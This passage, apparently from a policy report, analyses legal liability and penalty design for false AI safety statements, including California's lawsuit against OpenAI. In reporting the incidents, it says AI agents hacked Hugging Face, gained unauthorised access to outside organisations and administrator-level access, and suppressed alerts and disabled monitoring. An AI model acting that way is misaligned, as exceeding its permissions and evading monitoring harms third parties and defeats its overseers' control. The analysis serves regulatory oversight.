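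The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already disclosed documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient.

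Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Commission could point to Article 55, which requires a developer of models with systemic risk to address risks from their "development" as well as from their release and use. OpenAI might reply that this covers only the development of models it goes on to release. If OpenAI were right, a company could avoid European scrutiny of its most dangerous tests by not releasing the model.

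The Commission also needs people who can tell a sound test from a poor one. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on developers' claims (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Until those are ready, its power to evaluate a model will be hard to use without outside experts.

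### General laws against fraud and deception

A company that lies about safety can also break laws that were not written for AI. These laws cover developers of any size, and some allow prison sentences. But each protects a particular group, such as customers, investors or federal officials, so the same invented test score may be an offence in one document and not in another.

| Law | What an authority must prove | When an invented score would qualify | Main sanctions |
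|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them | Customers see the score and would care about it | Usually an order; fines if the company breaks it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | The company uses the score to reassure the public | Up to $2,500 per violation; injunction; repayment |
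| Federal false-statements law (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | A knowing and wilful falsehood, capable of influencing a decision, in a matter under federal jurisdiction | The company gives the score to a federal body | Up to five years in prison; fines |
| Securities fraud (section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act) | A false or misleading statement, important to a reasonable investor, made intentionally or recklessly in connection with a share sale or purchase | The score affects what investors would pay | Civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
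| False Claims Act | A false claim for federal money, or a false statement that supports one, made at least recklessly and important to the decision to pay | An agency buys the model in reliance on the score | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |

Consumer law requires the least proof, because an authority need not show that the company meant to deceive anyone. States have already used it against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which SB 53's penalty clause does not allow. According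 to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight.

The hardest part of a consumer case is showing that the false statement mattered to customers, since few people choose a chatbot by its score on a test of biological weapons knowledge. This is easier to show if the buyer is a hospital that wants to know whether an AI agent will stay within its permissions.

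The federal false-statements law would apply to a company that gave invented results to CAISI, the federal testing centre, even if the company was not under oath and even though its agreement with CAISI is voluntary. The government would not have to show that officials believed the results. The law would not ordinarily cover a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, because that office is not federal, or most reports under the White House accord of September 2026, because they go to a company's own board.

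Prosecutors would have to prove that someone knew the score was false. An engineer who invented it would have known, but a manager who passed it on in good faith would not. American law generally holds a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit, so the government could charge the developer even if its executives knew nothing about it.

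Securities law matters more now that AI developers are selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, went public in June 2026, and OpenAI confidentially filed for its own offering the same month (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). If the document that registers shares for sale contains a materially false statement, investors can sue the company without proving intent. For a false statement made elsewhere, they must show that the company lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

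American courts usually dismiss securities claims based on vague optimism, such as "we take safety extremely seriously". An invented test score is specific, so it would support a much stronger claim, provided that investors would have cared about it. They probably would have cared if the true score would have delayed a profitable model by six months, but they might not have if the model was a minor product.

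Among US legal routes, the False Claims Act could produce the largest payments. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose a department paid a developer the full $200 million, then learned that the developer had falsely claimed to have run a test the contract required. If the model was worth a quarter less than promised, the government lost $50 million and could recover three times that, or $150 million. But if officials had known about the missing test and kept paying, the company could argue that the test did not matter to them.

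The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the proceeds. Dinesh Thakur used it against Ranbaxy. An engineer at an AI company could do the same, but only if the false result affected federal spending.

### California v. OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the most important test so far of how general law applies to a frontier developer's safety statements. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

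The California Attorney General's deception claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its assurances of strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its test environment was not secure, and that in one episode experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

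OpenAI could point to documents in which it disclosed the limits of its oversight, such as the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could answer that the public hears the general assurances but seldom reads system cards. The outcome will depend largely on the exact wording of each assurance, because "we monitor our models" is easier to defend than "we monitor them constantly".

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state still wants a full account of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted.

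*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also said it had notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings and still withhold the records that investigators most want. The lawsuit may resolve the question because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. The process could also end early if the parties settle. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, and the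 Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes these changes as monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)).

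### Why the caption does not cite SB 53

The complaint's heading cites only unfair competition and nuisance law as its legal basis, although SB 53 was in force during the attack.

The state has an easier case under the general laws because it does not have to connect OpenAI's assurances to a catastrophic risk. It also does not have to argue that the attack was a critical safety incident, when its own Office of Emergency Services had said it was not. OpenAI, for its part, cannot use SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements.

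The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the value of the tests. Such claims have a mixed record against manufacturers. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to treat the marketing of opioids as a nuisance. The alleged danger in OpenAI's case came from the company's own experiments rather than a product it had sold, which makes the case more like one against a factory that pollutes its neighbours, a traditional subject of nuisance law.

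The choice of law also affects the penalty. The maximum for one violation of SB 53 equals the total for 400 violations at $2,500 each. But California courts may count each misleading communication separately, so the method of counting could matter more than the amount per violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a judge found that OpenAI had made 100,000 misleading communications, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. If the judge counted only a handful of blog posts, each defendant would owe at most $2,500 per post.

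The state could win without a court deciding what counts as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, or how far the good-faith exception extends. The caption does not exclude SB 53 completely, since the state could argue that a breach of it was an "unlawful" practice. Unless a court takes up that argument, developers and regulators will have to wait for another case to settle these questions.

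Bonta may also have authority that applies only to OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI broke that agreement, the state could try to enforce it without relying on SB 53 or proving that anyone was misled.

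### Federal attempts to override state law

The state laws might not last long enough for courts to interpret them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, a state law that conflicts with it. An executive order cannot do this on its own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, so the Trump administration has had to use lawsuits, funding conditions and proposals to Congress.

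On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo followed on 9 January. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds and required the Commerce Department to identify such laws by 11 March (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Manatt names SB 53 as a possible target.

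The first major dispute was over Colorado's AI Act, which would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex in violation of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). That argument would hardly apply to SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

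In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. The commission's theory looks especially weak against SB 53, which has little to conflict with because no federal scheme requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

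Congress could remove that doubt with a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A year later Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so a suit like California v. OpenAI could probably continue even if the bill preempted SB 53.

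On 19 November, Trahan proposed revising the plan so that federal law would be a minimum and states could keep any rule that protects the public more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on. It adds that Democrats, who won both houses in November, hold at least 259 seats in the new House.

A federal minimum would create disputes over which law applies. Suppose the federal law set a $10 million fine for false statements but covered only statements to the government, while SB 53 kept its $1 million limit and covered public statements too. One could plausibly argue that either law is more protective. Unless Congress said who decides, a developer accused of lying could spend its first year in court arguing that the state law no longer applied.

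### Challenges to compelled disclosure

Developers can also argue that a state violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to give customers or investors facts about a transaction, and treat these disclosures as commercial speech. They apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law.

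xAI raised this argument in December 2025 against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use, as an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) shows. He also found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally.

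xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, seemed sceptical of its case (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*).

A Ninth Circuit ruling nine days earlier is more useful for predicting what would happen to SB 53. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California climate-reporting laws. The court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, because these facts bear on investment. But it held that California probably could not require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

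The court also found that a separate duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that this law required predictive and subjective judgements about climate risk and business strategy. The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges would have blocked the emissions reports too.

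SB 53 requires developers both to disclose facts and to explain their approach to catastrophic risk. A court would probably let California demand facts about a company's own operations, such as which model it tested, what the model scored and whether outsiders took part. The duty to explain is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it requires developers to predict events that have never happened. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks without endorsing any state policy, and that the risk comes from their own products.

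The ban on false statements has a firmer basis because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. An invented score in a document that helps customers choose a model would probably count as commercial speech, though an executive's essay about the future of humanity might not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so even a deliberate lie can have some protection when it is not part of a fraud.

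If courts struck down the duty to publish a framework but upheld the ban on lying, a developer could avoid liability by publishing less. California could reduce that risk by requiring more facts, such as which version was tested and the number of attempts, and fewer explanations, since courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose facts than a duty to explain.

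## How large penalties must be, and what they do to candour

A penalty discourages a false safety statement only if the company expects to lose more by lying than it gains. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime like any other choice, which people make when it promises them more than the lawful alternatives. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state this as a comparison between the gain g and the expected penalty, which is the penalty F multiplied by the chance p of having to pay it. Lying does not pay if

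p × F > g, or equivalently F > g / p.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a false test score lets a developer launch a model a month early, which is worth $100 million, and that the chance of detection is 20 percent. The penalty must then exceed $500 million to deter the developer. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be too small even if detection were certain, because the developer would still gain $99 million. The European maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That would be enough, because the expected penalty of $120 million exceeds the gain.

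California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million late in the legislative process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but even $10 million would also have been too small. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training for a first offence, and 30 percent for later ones. For a run that used $1 billion of computing, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

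Companies also expect to pay less than the maximum. If the regulator can prove only half of the lies it detects, the chance of paying falls from 20 to 10 percent and the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter lying. If the chance stays at 20 percent but the company expects to settle for 40 percent of a $600 million fine, its expected penalty is only $48 million. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements weaken deterrence, although legislators can compensate by raising the maximum.

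A company caught lying may also lose customers and face lawsuits. If exposure would cost it $500 million in cancelled contracts, even a small fine would satisfy the condition. Such losses would probably be smaller if the lie were in the confidential summaries that developers send to the state, since customers never read them.

### Counting violations

The result can also depend on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not settle. The table continues the example in which the expected penalty must exceed $100 million. The last row uses the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law.

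| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false score, at $1 million | 1 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Each of five documents that repeat it, at $1 million | 5 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Each day it stays online for four months, at $1 million | 120 | $120 million | $24 million |
| Each day it stays online for two years, at $1 million | 730 | $730 million | $146 million |
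| Each customer who received it, at $2,500 | 300,000 | $750 million | $150 million |

Counting violations by the day gives a company a reason to correct a false statement early. But a developer that replaces its model every four months, and takes down the old report each time, would never owe enough to deter it. Counting violations by the customer makes the penalty depend on how widely the company advertised the score, which has little to do with how dangerous the lie was. Setting the penalty as a percentage of turnover avoids most of the argument over how to count violations.

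### Why audits should be random

The chance of detection depends on how often the regulator inspects, and a regulator may inspect less when it expects companies to behave. Game theorists model this as the inspection game. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator k, exposing a lie is worth r to it, and inspecting a false report always exposes the lie. If the developer always told the truth, the regulator would save money by never inspecting, and the developer could then profit by lying. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would stop lying and the inspections would be wasted. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so both have to randomise.

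Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, show that in equilibrium the regulator inspects with probability g / F, where g is the gain from breaking the rule and F is the penalty. The other side breaks the rule with probability k / r, where k is the regulator's cost of inspecting and r is its reward for catching a violation. If a developer gains $100 million by lying and the penalty is $600 million, the regulator inspects one report in six. If legislators double the penalty, the regulator inspects one in twelve and the developer lies as often as before, because k / r does not depend on the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". The result holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain. With a $1 million fine, the developer lies however often the regulator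 inspects.

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal money from another participant, and others could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. In theory, the harsher punishment should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Both fell, but inspections fell less than predicted. Larger fines therefore deterred theft in the laboratory, although inspectors partly offset the effect by inspecting less often.

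A legislature can avoid the paradox by fixing a minimum inspection rate. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how an inspector can move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the penalty is $600 million and every audit of a false report exposes the lie, a binding promise to audit 20 percent of reports makes lying unprofitable. The regulator should publish the rate but keep secret which reports it will audit.

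Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors ran only every sixth day, on dates that companies and cities knew in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days, because polluters cut emissions briefly when the monitors were on. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution rose by about 9 percent on average when monitors that ran every third day were off. It found no proof of deliberate evasion at any particular site, but advised the agency to stop publishing the schedule. A frontier developer that knew the date of its yearly audit could similarly test carefully only in the weeks before it.

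The quality of each audit matters as well as its timing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching one particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 percent, and rises to 69 percent over three yearly audits if the fault persists. If the 20 controls were safety tests and one result was false, a 32 percent chance of detection would lower the necessary penalty from $500 million to about $313 million. If the auditor always included the tests that decide which safeguards a model needs, and the false result was among them, the chance of detection would be 80 percent and the penalty would have to exceed only $125 million.

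### Where fines and inspections stop substituting for each other

Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why a regulator cannot rely on very rare inspections and enormous fines to save money. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $10 billion. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so that threat means little to a start-up with $200 million. Juries may hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty, and companies facing one have more reason to spend money on concealment.

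*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) argues that when people are unsure what the law forbids, higher fines may make enforcers less willing to punish, and so weaken deterrence. Nobody yet knows how courts will read "materially false or misleading" in SB 53, so judges might be unwilling to impose a very large fine.

The expected penalty also has to rise with the harm, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. If exaggerating one score already carried the maximum penalty, a company that had done so would face no further penalty for destroying the test logs.

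More inspection cannot fully replace a large penalty either. Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 40 percent cuts the necessary penalty from $500 million to $250 million, and raising it to 80 percent cuts the penalty to $125 million. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would have to exceed the $100 million gain.

### Certainty and severity in other fields

Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the punishment does. Later research on individual offenders largely agrees. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than severe punishment does. One reason is that offenders often know little about the penalties. A frontier developer's lawyers know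 them exactly, so the finding may not apply well to these companies.

The evidence on companies is weaker. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that punitive sanctions tended to deter, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions relied on that review to rate such strategies "Ineffective" in its own *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, citing ten studies that together showed no significant effect of punitive sanctions on companies.

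Some of the same researchers later pooled 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They found that regulation, including inspections, was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, though it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

These reviews suggest that legislators should not expect much from raising fines alone. The experiment in Gujarat supports this, since plants polluted less once the regulator had accurate audits to act on. However, the reviews do not show that a $600 million fine would fail. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done, and Becker's theory also predicts that fines will fail under those conditions.

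### Remedies other than a company fine

A fine on the company may not affect the person who decides to lie. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a firm can threaten an employee only with dismissal or lost pay, and that personal criminal liability can help when those threats are too weak to prevent serious misconduct. A company can reimburse an executive's fine, but the executive must serve any prison sentence personally.

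The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is the main American model. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison.

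The evidence on its effects is mixed. In 2008 the accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys reported that after the Act, American companies manipulated their accounts less but increasingly changed real business decisions to improve their reported results, for example by cutting research spending. The Act also strengthened audits and internal controls, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures. Convictions are also hard to win. In 2005 a jury acquitted HealthSouth's former chief executive Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under the certification rule, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

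Staff at an AI developer might similarly switch from inventing scores to choosing easier tests if an executive had to swear that every reported score was accurate. A certificate should therefore also cover how the company tested, including the number of attempts and any results it left out.

Making a company surrender its profits from lying matches the penalty to the gain, so legislators need not guess the gain in advance. But this is too weak by itself. In the example, a company that must surrender $100 million if caught has an 80 percent chance of keeping it, so its expected profit is still $80 million. A further penalty of more than $400 million is needed to make lying unprofitable. A court would also struggle to work out how much of a developer's revenue came from launching one month early.

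Suspending a model's release costs the company roughly what it gained. If each month is worth $100 million, a six-month suspension costs as much as the European fine, and it stops a possibly dangerous model from causing harm in the meantime. Regulators may hesitate to block a valuable model, so a shorter suspension that lasts until an independent evaluator has repeated the disputed tests would be easier to justify.

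Closer supervision after a breach raises the chance of catching the next lie. Raising that chance from 20 to 60 percent would reduce the necessary penalty from $500 million to about $167 million. Polinsky and Shavell say repeat offenders can be treated more severely because the prospect discourages the first offence and because a past offence is evidence that the company may offend again. Supervision still needs someone to enforce it, as the Justice Department learned when Boeing failed to set up the anti-fraud programme it had promised.

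### The objection that penalties cause silence

Larger penalties for false statements could leave the public with less information about AI risks. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law penalises a false statement but not silence.
2. Even an honest statement carries some risk, because a court may later judge it misleading.
3. Developers reduce that risk by testing less, saying less and wording their reports vaguely.
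4. The public loses more from this than it gains from fewer lies.

Silence is sometimes illegal, since a large frontier developer breaks SB 53 if it leaves a required risk assessment out of its transparency report. But developers still choose their own tests and don't have to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts. An executive who warns publicly that the next model could be dangerous takes a small legal risk that a silent one avoids.

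The good-faith exception reduces the risk to honest companies without removing it, because a company cannot be sure a court will find its statement reasonable. Suppose the chance of a wrong judgment against an honest, detailed report is 1 percent. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $10,000, which hardly matters. With a $600 million fine, it is $6 million, and a lawyer might sensibly advise the company to delete every detail the law does not require. A fine large enough to deter liars therefore also gives honest developers a stronger reason to be vague.

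There is evidence that companies react this way. In 2009 the accounting researchers Rogers and Van Buskirk reported that American companies gave investors less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Testing less is also a plausible reaction, since a company cannot hide a result it never obtained. Polinsky and Shavell similarly mention that a company may avoid monitoring its employees for misconduct if discovering and reporting a violation would make it liable.

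It is much less certain that the public loses overall. Readers of a vague report can at least tell that they know little, while a false one may persuade a hospital or a government to rely on a dangerous model. But silence can be just as harmful. The expert group behind SB 53 cited the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. A ban on false statements would not by itself have made those companies publish their research.

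### How well the replies work

The best way to keep large penalties from discouraging candour is to require developers to run certain tests and disclose specified facts about them. If every developer must report its model version, number of attempts and complete results, its lawyers cannot leave these out as a precaution. The penalty for omitting a required fact must match the penalty for lying about it. If the fine were $600 million for lying and $1 million for omission, a company with a bad result would leave it out and pay the smaller fine. Regulators will not think of every useful test, so developers also need some protection when they volunteer information beyond what the duty requires.

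Leniency for companies that correct themselves can provide part of that protection. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, so the expected fine is $100. If offenders who report themselves pay $99, they have a reason to confess, and the fine deters violations almost as well as before. With a $600 million fine and a 20 percent chance of detection, the equivalent fine for self-reporting is just under $120 million. That still exceeds the $100 million gain, so a developer could not profit by lying and then confessing. A company should pay nothing for an honest mistake that it corrects within a few days of discovering it.

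Experience with price-fixing cartels supports leniency. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation had started. The economist Nathan Miller reported in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose at first and then fell below their earlier level. Leniency would produce this pattern if it exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But cartel members race to confess before their partners do, while a false safety report usually involves only one company. The company's employees are more likely to race each other, so those who cooperate should get leniency as well. Otherwise an executive who had signed a false certificate would have a strong reason to block the company's confession.

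Confidential channels let a developer describe a weakness to the state without informing rivals, hackers or people who might sue. SB 53 already has such a channel for assessments of risks from internal use, which legislators removed from the public disclosure rules. Confidential reports need more auditing than public ones.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. Without that condition, a safe harbour could protect an auditor who approved a false report without looking at the logs. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial auditors.

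### A scheme that combines them

A coherent scheme would raise the chance of detection first, because that allows smaller fines, which discourage candour less. If audits caught half of all false statements, the penalty in the example would have to exceed only $200 million, so a fine of 1.25 percent of the company's $20 billion turnover, or $250 million, would be enough. The 1 percent risk of a wrong judgment would then have an expected cost to an honest company of $2.5 million instead of $6 million.

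| Part of the scheme | Basis |
|---|---|
| Random audits at a fixed minimum rate, concentrated on the tests that decide safeguards | Evidence from pollution control and laboratory experiments; reasoning for AI |
| Fines linked to turnover, rising with the seriousness of the lie | Mainly reasoning; studies of corporate penalties found weak effects |
| A duty to disclose specified test facts, with equal penalties for omission and falsehood | Reasoning, with some evidence that the fear of lawsuits reduces disclosure |
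| A named executive who certifies those facts, but not predictions | Mixed evidence from financial reporting |
| No penalty for promptly corrected mistakes, and a reduced one for lies confessed before an inquiry | Theory and evidence from cartels |
| Closer supervision after a proven lie | Reasoning, with some evidence that combined measures deter companies |

The turnover-linked fines should apply to the required documents and to specific factual claims elsewhere, such as a score in an advertisement, but not to an executive's honest opinion about future risks. The exact percentage of turnover is the least certain part of the scheme because nobody has measured how often developers misreport safety tests or how often a regulator would catch them. A regulator could begin to estimate both by auditing randomly chosen reports each year and publishing how many it audited and how many were false.
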